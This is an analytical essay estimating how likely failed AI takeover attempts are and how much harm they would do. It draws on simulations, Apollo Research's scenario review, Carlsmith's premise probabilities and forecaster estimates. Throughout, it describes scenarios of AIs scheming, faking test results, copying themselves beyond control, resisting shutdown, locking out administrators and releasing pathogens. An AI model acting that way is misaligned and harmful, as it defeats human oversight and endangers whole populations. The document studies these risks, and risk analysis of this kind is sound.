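A sceptic in the same thread replied that AIs would surely deceive people for smaller gains first, just as people deceive one another without being able to conquer the world. For example, an AI running a company might embezzle from it. The sceptic accepted that we might not see a failed attempt at world takeover before a successful one, but didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future.

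The sceptic also gave some rough probabilities, assuming that AI capabilities don't jump suddenly and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs able to do such damage deliberately are doing a significant amount of work. The sceptic gave a 60 per cent chance of a major incident, such as an AI that blows up an "enemy building" and hides its plan from everyone, including its users. The sceptic put the chance of an AI trying and failing to take over the world at 20 per cent, and said this figure mostly reflected a reluctance to rule it out.

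Neither number measures the share of takeover attempts that would fail. The first includes incidents in which the AI isn't trying to take over, and the second leaves out attempts that other AIs defeat. Both come from a discussion that used GPT-3 as its example of a current system.

The argument from the order of skills depends heavily on AIs being able to judge their chances of success. A schemer can't practise taking over the world and learn from its mistakes, as it can with deception. Developers may also stage false opportunities to see what it does. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might therefore avoid any misbehaviour until they are extremely confident of getting away with it, and that AIs of roughly human ability might struggle to become that confident. This would make early attempts less common, unless some AIs were overconfident.

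### Overconfident AIs

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that such AIs would attack first. The title refers to a player in a video of an online game who charges at the monsters while the rest of his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, points out that even very intelligent people can hold foolish beliefs, and expects the same of some advanced AIs. Working out how to defeat humanity would involve predicting how people will react and perhaps designing new technology. An AI could test many of its assumptions only through experiments that might expose it.

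titotal illustrates this with a simple simulation of a thousand AIs that are all secretly planning to take over. An AI needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning, say 80 per cent, but none of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate of how long it needs. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. The AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, and in most runs it does so after only about three or four years.

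With fewer AIs, the first attack comes later but is still usually premature. In titotal's simulation with ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about seven and a half years. If each AI is equally likely to guess too high or too low, the chance that none of the ten attacks early is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). With three AIs, the chance is one in eight.

titotal also simulated companies releasing better AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needed fell from ten years to one, and its estimates became more accurate. Across 10,000 runs, half of the first attacks came within 1.7 years, and half were at least 7.6 years premature. titotal could make the first attack come on time by spreading the releases over 50 years and having the earliest AIs need a century of preparation. Even badly overconfident early AIs were then still preparing when better ones arrived. When the earliest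 AIs needed 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

titotal warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously, and the result depends on some strong assumptions. The AIs make their errors independently, but a thousand copies of one model might all make the same error, in which case they would behave more like a single AI. Each AI also makes one estimate and sticks to it. A real AI that had expected to need three years would probably notice in the third year that it wasn't ready. Nor do the AIs allow for the fact that whichever of them is keenest to attack has probably been too optimistic.

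The simulation does show why the limit on failure rates could mislead us. A group of AIs can estimate their chances correctly on average, yet the estimates of those that act can still be much too high, because the most optimistic AIs act first. Suppose an AI attacks once it believes its chance of success is at least 50 per cent. If its estimates are calibrated, it will fail at most half the time, but if its real chance is 5 per cent when it attacks, such attempts will fail 19 times in 20.

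People disagree about whether an AI could be this foolish and still be dangerous. One commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggested that the first AIs able to attempt a takeover might not be very rational, so some would break out too early and others would wait too long. Another guessed that any AI with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be quite rational, although weaker AIs would probably act recklessly before then. The first commenter replied that an AI could understand the world well and still reason badly about its own values and its future self, since its training might not have tested it on those.

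If reckless attempts come only from AIs with almost no chance of winning, many of them may fail harmlessly. titotal expects bad forecasters to be bad at conquest too. But Taylor argues that an AI may be much better at hacking than at judging its chances, and titotal notes that many people who tried and failed to conquer the world still killed a great many others.

### Rebellion without a plan

An AI might also rebel without having planned to. Carlsmith describes AIs that don't scheme during training but whose values are slightly wrong in a way that testing doesn't reveal. Such an AI might later try to take over because it is in a situation very unlike its training, gains an option it never had before, or thinks harder about its goals. For example, an administrator might accidentally give control of a company's whole network to an AI that manages its servers and has never thought about power.

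Carlsmith worries less about these AIs than about schemers, because these AIs don't cheat on safety tests or plant security holes for later use. Lack of preparation should also make their attempts more likely to fail. The AI that manages the servers won't have waited for good odds. It has no hidden copies or allies, and it may not have planned what to do when engineers start unplugging machines.

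But an AI that starts late may already be very capable. *Can the AI afford to wait?* raises the possibility that AIs become able to take over well before any of them thinks of trying. This might happen if nothing in their work gave them a reason to think about it. The first AI to have the idea would then be much stronger than it needed to be, and its attempt might succeed even without preparation. If many copies reached the same conclusion at once, perhaps because they had all read the same news, people would have even less chance to stop them.

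### What theory leaves open

Failed attempts should be more common if AIs expect to lose their goals or their opportunity soon, have little to lose, differ from one another, or overestimate their chances. They should be rarer if AIs can pass on their goals and coordinate with one another. But the theory doesn't establish which of these conditions will hold, so it can't be used to predict how often attempts will fail. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would kill everyone, concedes that it isn't an easy call whether any major alarming events will come first.

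*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that knows people may shut it down and can choose to confront them first, though confrontation has some downside for the AI. To keep the analysis simple, the model assumes that a confrontation always succeeds. The model can therefore help show when an AI would prefer confrontation, but not what happens if the AI loses.

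The calculations in this section allow for failure, but they count only its consequences for the AI. Suppose two AIs each have a 20 per cent chance of success and agree on how much each outcome is worth. One plans to blackmail a few officials, while the other plans to release a pathogen. The formula gives the same result for both, but if both attempts fail, the first may have ruined a few careers and the second may have killed a million people.

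## What written scenarios say about the harm

Researchers have had to imagine a failed attempt to judge what one might do to bystanders. Some of their scenarios are long stories with dates and invented companies, and others are a few sentences in a technical paper. A scenario can show how one event might lead to the next and where people could step in, but it is poor evidence of how likely those events are, because its author chose all of them.

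### Apollo Research's review

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They found 40 scenarios that explain in detail how an AI could cause a bad outcome and that fit at least one of four legal or expert definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail for the team to estimate the cost of the outcome in dollars.

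The review sorts events into three categories. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. For example, an OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and the main example is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

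Stix and colleagues place each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires both preventing further action by the AI and stopping whatever it has already started. For example, engineers might unplug an AI an hour after it released a virus, but the virus could keep spreading for months.

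### From dollars to scores

The review uses economic cost as a stand-in for both axes and converts it to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that turns 10 into that number, so it is 9 for a billion (10⁹) and 12 for a trillion (10¹²). The $550 trillion in the denominator is roughly the review's estimate of the cost of human extinction, and its logarithm is about 14.74.

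The lower boundary of bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, which Stix and colleagues took from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. Its logarithm is about 9.15, so it scores 62 (100 × 9.15/14.74). A trillion dollars is about 700 times as much damage but scores 81, only 19 points higher, because each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. A score of 50 corresponds to about $23 million.

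The table gives the review's cost estimates and the resulting scores. The middle column is a judgment about whether the AI in each passage is seeking power or only doing its job badly.

| What happens | Is the AI after power? | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself, steals billions and bribes people to approve its code | Yes | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | No | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
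| AIs that balance the electricity grid cause long blackouts | No | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a conflict | No | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A cybersecurity AI locks administrators out of vital systems | No | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Yes | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| People shut down a runaway web of automated production | No | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
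| An AI releases a pandemic virus | Yes | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Humanity goes extinct (four scenarios) | Yes in three, no in one | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

Half of the estimates come from published figures for similar events, and Stix and colleagues calculated the rest. For the blackouts, they assumed that between 5 and 15 per cent of electricity demand in the US and the EU would go unmet for three months. In the low case, the shortfall is about 82 million megawatt-hours, which costs $820 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The high case comes to $3.69 trillion, and the table shows the average.

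### Problems with the method

Each scenario has a single cost estimate that sets its score for both severity and persistence, so all 12 lie on one diagonal line. Stix and colleagues consider the two measures roughly equivalent for these scenarios, since harm that lasts longer usually costs more. But an AI that crashes a stock exchange for an afternoon might cost as much as one that hides in hospital networks for five years, and the first would be far easier to get rid of.

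Other classifications deal with recovery more directly. Gruetzemacher first separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, level 5 means that corrective measures no longer work and few options remain for containing the harm.

The dollar figures also depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. For the pandemic virus, Stix and colleagues assumed that between 25 and 35 per cent of humanity would die, and they valued each life at $50,000. US regulators have generally used more than $10 million. At $10 million each, two billion deaths would cost $20 quadrillion and score 111, far beyond the review's mark for an existential catastrophe, although six billion people would still be alive. At $50,000 each, sixty deaths would cost $3 million, so an AI that killed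 sixty patients and did little other damage would fall below the review's threshold and count as a deviation.

The sample is small, and some of the scenarios are closely related. The 12 scenarios come from eight works. Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research institute, wrote three of them in one work, and the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote three in another. Critch and Russell's story about automated production appears twice, as bounded in its best case, where people shut the system down and suffer decades of economic disruption, and as strict in its worst case, where humanity dies out before it can organise a defence.

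People chose which scenarios to write about, so eight out of 12 is not a reliable estimate of the share among real events. Even if the scenarios were 12 real events picked at random, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 35 and 90 per cent. Stix and colleagues make no claim about how likely any of the scenarios is.

Their selection also leaves out two outcomes that matter a great deal for takeover attempts. One is harmless failure, which does no serious damage to price. For example, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, and the review prices the one in which an AI kills everybody. In the other, the company discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down, as AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) recounts.

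Takeovers that leave people alive are missing too, because Stix and colleagues considered human disempowerment too uncertain to include. Two of their sources, Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and a paper by Leonard Dung, are mainly about permanent disempowerment. The review prices both as extinction because Carlsmith calls extinction a salient route to disempowerment and Dung thinks it is the most likely form of disempowerment. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to price, which may have increased its share of the sample.

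### Few of the scenarios describe a failed takeover

Of the six scenarios in which the AI seeks power, three have bounded outcomes and three end in extinction. The full set has eight bounded outcomes and four extinctions, but in five of the eight bounded scenarios the AI does its job badly rather than seeks power.

Even the three bounded scenarios don't describe an attempt that people stopped. In a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, an AI hacks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve all the code it submits. It empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to interfere. This AI might not be attempting a takeover, since its only goal could be to get its code approved.

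The other two scenarios are more clearly bids for power. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen imagine an AI that fakes its test results, copies itself to data centres around the world and helps terrorist groups release biological weapons. In a scenario by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, an AI secretly prepares a lethal virus. People then need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine, during which the AI might release more viruses.

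Both passages stop while the AI is still at large. They count as bounded only because Stix and colleagues, in estimating the harm, assumed that Barnett and Gillen's weapons would do about as much damage as COVID-19 and that Bengio's virus would kill at most 35 per cent of people. Another writer could continue either story to a successful takeover. The 12 passages therefore contain no clear case of a takeover attempt that does serious harm and then fails, although they suggest how an attempt could do such harm.

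### Harm as a means to power

An AI may do damage because the damage helps it. It might rob banks to pay for computing power, or attack infrastructure to frighten a government into giving in. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares several stories about escaped AIs. In one, *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, an AI named ALICE escapes from Google DeepMind, attacks public infrastructure, and a few days later contacts the US president with demands. A threat like this works only while people still have something to lose, so a blackmailer has some reason to stop short of total destruction.

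An AI that wants to weaken people has less reason to hold back. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI named U3 provokes a conflict between the US and China, hoping for a full-scale nuclear war. The war stays smaller than U3 wanted, but U3 still releases engineered pathogens in 30 major cities. If people had discovered and stopped U3 after the war began but before it released the pathogens, the story would have described a failed takeover attempt that caused a war.

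### Harm as a side effect

Kalra and Boudreaux's scenarios, published in 2025, are mostly about AIs that pursue a reasonable goal too far. In one, AIs that manage the electricity grid run out of easy savings, so they make blackouts longer and more frequent. People respond by buying batteries, which increases demand, and the AIs then restrict battery production. By 2028, some of them block human intervention altogether. In another, a military AI misinterprets Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones to jam signals. China reacts quickly, and both sides mobilise more AI systems, which misread one another.

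Their "CyberChain Reaction" begins with a cybersecurity AI that greatly reduces the number of security incidents, so organisations adopt it quickly. By 2027 it runs across many industries. In 2028 it starts to pursue perfect security. It floods security teams with alerts, treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out. When people try to shut it down, it classes the attempts as threats and tightens its restrictions. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl while the AI keeps optimising, "unaware it's undermining core functions".

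This AI seizes other people's computers and resists removal because both help it do its job. It isn't a schemer, and nothing in the story suggests that it expects to control humanity.

A real takeover attempt could also have side effects. An AI that secretly ran copies of itself on a hospital's servers might unintentionally slow down the patient records system. It might even prefer to avoid this, since a slowdown could lead engineers to investigate.

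### The cost of stopping it

Much of the damage in "CyberChain Reaction" comes after people decide to switch the AI off. They take whole systems offline, but the AI has embedded itself in backups and in firmware, the basic software built into devices. Recovery is slow because there are too few staff and records can't be accessed, and the US has to ask for foreign aid.

Stix and colleagues put the cost of this at $13.3 trillion, the average of two estimates based on hurricanes. If the whole US suffered as New York and New Jersey did from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the loss would be $1.28 trillion. If it suffered as Puerto Rico did from Hurricane Maria in 2017, the loss would be $25.4 trillion, or 87 per cent of US annual output. The average mostly reflects the Maria estimate, which is about 20 times the Sandy one.

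Shutting an AI down is more disruptive when other services depend on the same machines. For example, switching off a server that also handles wages and prescriptions would interrupt both. An AI that seeks power therefore has an incentive to install itself on the machines whose shutdown would cause the most disruption.

Containment might also do serious harm and still fail to stop the AI. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, another of the stories that *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares, an AI named Clippy has broken into a billion devices, and the authorities try to lock down the internet. Law-abiding companies comply, which causes an immediate global recession, but most of Clippy's networks keep running. The same lockdown might have worked against a weaker AI, and the recession would then have been part of a limited disaster.

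The people making such choices would have little experience to draw on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise, "Robot Insurgency", in which players formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response.

### Copies that survive

A failed takeover attempt may keep doing harm if some copies of the AI escape the cleanup. Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* imagines that governments never manage to remove them all. In mid-2026 a developer releases an AI that anyone can download and that can copy itself from one rented server to another. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out to make money. About 100,000 copies are running by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027.

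Governments could get rid of all the AI copies only by shutting down most data centres, which isn't practical, so they go after the most harmful first. In November 2026, 70 per cent of the copies are trying to earn money, legally or otherwise, and 20 per cent are fighting cyberwars that states started. Another 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals, and 3 per cent, or about 3,000 copies, are deliberately destructive and attack power grids, ports and water treatment plants. Most of the attacks fail, because the AIs are only about as good at hacking as human professionals. But they also choose targets that are poorly defended because human attackers usually ignore them, such as disaster relief, and poorer countries suffer most.

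In Ånestrand's scenario, the first AI capable of copying itself beyond human control appears in early 2026. METR found that in February and March 2026, agents inside the leading AI companies could not yet make a rogue deployment highly robust, which suggests that this date was too early. Few of the scenario's AIs are attempting a takeover, because most are following someone's instructions to make money.

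The difficulty of removing every copy would be more serious after a real attempt, because the surviving copies would have the same reasons to seek power as before. Ånestrand expects a much more capable AI to lie low after escaping, to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Causing human extinction may be much harder than writing about it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, looked for ways an AI might do it. They left aside whether an AI would want to. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed.

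They looked first at nuclear war. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

A pandemic was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI could probably kill close to 100 per cent of people with a combination of pathogens, but it would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

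Climate change from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's yearly plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

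Vermeer's team judged extinction very hard to achieve but did not rule it out. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also need to keep operating without people, because the collapse of society would leave survivors for it to deal with. In the extinction ending of *AI 2027*, biological weapons kill most people within hours, and drones then hunt down survivors such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

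An AI that lacked any one of the four abilities would probably leave people alive, however much harm it did. Vermeer also says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A malfunction like the one in "CyberChain Reaction" would therefore be unlikely to kill everyone.

But the survivors would not necessarily be in charge. After its pathogens bring civilisation close to collapse, U3 offers the remaining people vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. This takeover succeeds even though people survive. Taking over might even be easier than causing extinction, since an AI that rules living people can have them run the power stations. Survival doesn't guarantee recovery either, since 800,000 scattered people might never rebuild.

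### Losing control when no AI gains it

People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, humanity's control includes its ability to feed itself, which an AI could destroy through disruption alone.

The paper describes the pursuit of a goal as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. In "CyberChain Reaction", the flood of alerts makes it harder for security teams to sense what is happening, and they can no longer intervene once the AI revokes their access. The AI makes it impossible for anyone else to run the hospitals and ports properly, but doesn't use them for any purpose of its own.

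Different people also hold control at different levels. An administrator can lose control of a hospital's network while doctors keep treating patients, and a hospital can close while the government keeps functioning. Whether humanity can recover from a failed takeover attempt depends on how many of these levels the damage reaches and how long it lasts.

This definition is very broad. The paper accepts that such losses have long been possible, and an ordinary power cut could count as one. It also faults Stix and colleagues for classifying losses of control without defining control. Its own definition doesn't help estimate how often takeover attempts would fail, but it rules out assuming that people must still be in control if the AI isn't.

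*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes an extreme case in which an American AI takes total control of US defence systems in May 2030. Within 12 hours, its Chinese counterpart identifies it as a near-certain threat and attacks. The two AIs destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, leaving humanity with seventeenth-century technology overnight. The world had only about half a billion people in the seventeenth century, so most of today's eight billion would probably starve. Despite billions of deaths, this would count as a failed takeover with recoverable harm if the American AI had been trying to take over the world, not just defend its country, and the survivors eventually rebuilt.

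The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social life, the economy and decision-making. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) considers how things might go badly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The author guesses that it would be a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to a single cause. If a failed takeover attempt were one of those factors, it would be hard to say how much of the harm it had caused.

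## What step-by-step risk estimates imply

Scenarios can suggest what a failed takeover would do to bystanders, but not how likely one is. Some researchers estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to catastrophe. They usually estimate the chance of the worst outcome, without separating disasters that humanity survives from the other remaining outcomes. Sometimes the probability of a survivable disaster can still be calculated from the steps.

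### Six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is a good place to start, because a dozen reviewers and a panel of forecasters later estimated the probability of its premises themselves. The argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. Every premise has a deadline of 2070.

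| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
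| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts premise 3 at 40 per cent because he expects it to be hard to control what an AI wants, but thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He puts premise 4 at 65 per cent because, if premise 3 is true, people are probably using systems that will misbehave. The remaining 35 per cent covers the possibility that people respond well to earlier warnings, that the systems are too limited to do so much damage, or that companies work hard to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. On premise 5, he sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of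 all human control, but also thinks that a world with that much damage would be in a dire state.

Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as very rough. His central estimate of existential catastrophe varied between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

### The outcome that the total leaves out

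Premise 5 lowers the cumulative probability from 13.5 to 5.4 per cent. The difference, 8.1 per cent (0.135 × 0.6), is the probability that AIs seeking power do more than a trillion dollars of damage but don't permanently disempower humanity by 2070. This outcome is one and a half times as likely as disempowerment. The final figure of 5.1 per cent excludes it because that figure covers only the cases in which every premise is true.

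Carlsmith invites readers with different expectations about AI progress to replace his first probability. Doing so doesn't change the ratio of one and a half, which depends only on premise 5. For someone who now considers premise 1 certain, the chance of disempowerment rises to 8.3 per cent and the chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment rises to 12.5 per cent.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 per cent. He didn't specify in the note which premises had become more likely, and the chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment depends heavily on which ones did. If he had doubled only premise 5, from 40 to 80 per cent, the chance of existential catastrophe would be about 10.3 per cent, and the chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment would fall to 2.7 per cent. If he had instead doubled the combined chance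 of the first four premises, the chance of existential catastrophe would be the same, but the chance of such damage without disempowerment would rise to 16.2 per cent, six times as high as in the first case.

In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three premises to check whether the number of premises had affected his answer. He gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and the product is still about 5 per cent. But the last premise goes directly from building misaligned systems to existential catastrophe, so nobody could use this version to calculate the chance of a disaster that stops short of one.

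### What the 8.1 per cent measures

The 8.1 per cent is not an estimate of how often takeover attempts fail, because Premise 4 also covers AIs that seek power without trying to control humanity. For example, an AI that manages investments might steal a billion dollars to report a better return. The premise adds up the damage from all such systems, so a thousand thefts of just over a billion dollars each would satisfy it, even if none of the AIs had a larger plan.

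The 8.1 per cent also includes some worlds that have not recovered. Carlsmith describes cases in which people can't remove a misaligned AI or aren't willing to accept the consequences of doing so. For example, the AI might have made so many copies of itself that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet. Humans might then end up unintentionally sharing power with AIs. Carlsmith calls this situation dire and doubts it would be stable, because AIs with long-term goals would keep trying to gain more power. If they disempowered humanity in 2071, the world would still count as one without disempowerment by 2070. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, objected to its general approach for a related reason. He wanted to ask not only whether humanity would avoid a catastrophe, but also how it could reach a state in which one was very unlikely.

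For these reasons, 8.1 per cent could be too high as an estimate of bounded disasters from takeover attempts. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every failure that costs less than a trillion dollars. Carlsmith compares this threshold with about six Hurricane Katrinas, at roughly $160 billion each. He puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $770 billion, so a failed takeover that did as much damage would not satisfy premise 4 and would be grouped with the cases in which nothing happened.

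Carlsmith finds it plausible that AIs will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, with serious consequences, before people contain them. He also expects a good number of warning shots before any failure large enough for premise 4. These smaller failures lower his probability for premise 4 because they give people a chance to prevent something worse, but he doesn't estimate their probability separately.

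A bounded disaster can also occur in a world that later loses control. If one AI does two trillion dollars of damage in 2040 and fails, and another takes over in 2050, the calculation counts that world only as a case of disempowerment. The chance that people contain at least one trillion-dollar failure could therefore be higher than 8.1 per cent. Under Carlsmith's numbers, it couldn't exceed 13.5 per cent unless such failures also happened in worlds where one of the first three premises was false.

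### How reviewers and forecasters rated the premises

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. It published numbers from twelve reviewers, ten of whom gave a probability for each of the first five premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views as a team, and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reported their median estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

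The last two columns of the table come from multiplying each set of numbers. The rows are ordered from the highest to the lowest probability for premise 5.

| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 2.3% | 44.4% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 7.9% | 31.6% |
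| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 25% | 5% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.0045% | 0.00002% |

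Five of the ten reviewers thought that damage on this scale would probably lead to disempowerment, three thought it probably would not, and two put the chance at exactly half. Carlsmith's ratio of one and a half is far from a consensus. Kokotajlo considers disempowerment 19 times as likely as trillion-dollar damage without it, while the superforecasters consider it one-nineteenth as likely.

People with very different views of the overall danger can give the middle outcome similar chances. Kokotajlo's estimate for disempowerment is more than 40 times Aschenbrenner's, but his estimate for the middle outcome is about half of Aschenbrenner's. A reviewer might give the middle outcome a very low chance either because they expect AIs to do little damage or because they expect AIs to win.

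Aschenbrenner thought people could correct an AI's misbehaviour fairly easily unless progress was explosive or many AIs worked together to deceive them for a long time. He expected people to have help from other AIs, good computer security and control over computing power. Kokotajlo thought much of the optimism about such corrections depended on warning shots, which people might never get in a useful form.

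The anonymous software engineer gave premise 4 a probability of only 10 per cent, partly because they were optimistic that warning shots and people's responses to them would prevent larger failures. This reviewer's estimates imply a 0.4 per cent chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment, but the reasoning seems to depend on smaller failures happening first. Some of those could easily do a billion dollars of damage, and none of them would be included in the calculation.

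The two remaining reviewers didn't give enough numbers for the table. One, an anonymous computer scientist, put premise 4 above 80 per cent and premise 5 far below 1 per cent, so almost all of the trillion-dollar disasters would stop short of disempowerment. The other, AI safety researcher Nate Soares, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that figure much too low. He put premise 1 at 85 per cent and the chance that alignment is difficult at 95 per cent. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 95 per cent if both were true, for a total of about 77 per cent. That leaves about 4 per cent for all other outcomes in a world with powerful, hard-to-align AI.

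Soares doubted the middle outcome because, he argued, only a narrow band of ability would let an AI do very great damage while people could still correct the problem. An AI below that band would be too weak to do so much harm, and one above it would succeed in taking over. The width of the band remains one of the main disagreements about failed takeovers. It should be wider if the threshold for damage is a billion dollars than if it is a trillion.

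### Whether the multiplication can be trusted

Soares and Kokotajlo both worried about what some writers call the multiple-stage fallacy. People may give each step a moderate probability without fully imagining that all the earlier steps have already happened. They may also avoid extreme probabilities, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower final probability. Kokotajlo put the chance of existential catastrophe at 65 per cent, although his numbers for the six premises multiply to only about 44 per cent.

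The superforecasters' numbers have a similar gap. Their medians multiply to about 0.2 per cent for existential catastrophe, but they gave about 1 per cent for all six premises being true. Medians of separate questions needn't multiply to the median of the whole, so the gap isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the 1 per cent is right and premise 5 accounts for the whole difference, premise 5 would have to be about 24 per cent instead of 5 per cent. The chance of trillion-dollar damage without disempowerment would then fall only from 9.9 to 7.9 per cent, but it would be about 3 times as likely as disempowerment instead of 19 times.

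Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible and adds that his total is a lower bound, since an AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. A bounded disaster could also happen even if one of the premises were false. He also points out that arguments with few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

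He moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' lower figures, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. The doubt about track records also applies to the middle outcome, since nobody has a record of predicting trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI.

### A tree with three outcomes

One more step is enough to give failed attempts their own probabilities. The tree below starts with the chance that an AI schemes, then the chance that a scheming AI attempts a takeover, and divides the attempts by how they end. The first figure matches the estimate of scheming in Carlsmith's 2023 report, but the others are invented, so all the results are illustrative.

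| Branch | Probability at this step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| An AI schemes | 25% | 25% |
| A scheming AI attempts a takeover | 40% | 10% |
| The attempt is a successful takeover | 30% | 3% |
| The attempt is a bounded disaster | 20% | 2% |
| The attempt is a harmless failure | 50% | 5% |

The last three rows add up to the 10 per cent chance of an attempt. In the other 90 per cent of cases, either no AI is a schemer (75 per cent) or there is a schemer but it never finds an attempt worthwhile (15 per cent).

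If someone published only the overall chances of scheming (25 per cent) and of a successful takeover (3 per cent), the chance of a bounded disaster could be anything from zero to 22 per cent. Publishing the chance of an attempt as well would narrow this to between zero and 7 per cent. Only an estimate of the share of failed attempts that end in a bounded disaster could narrow it further.

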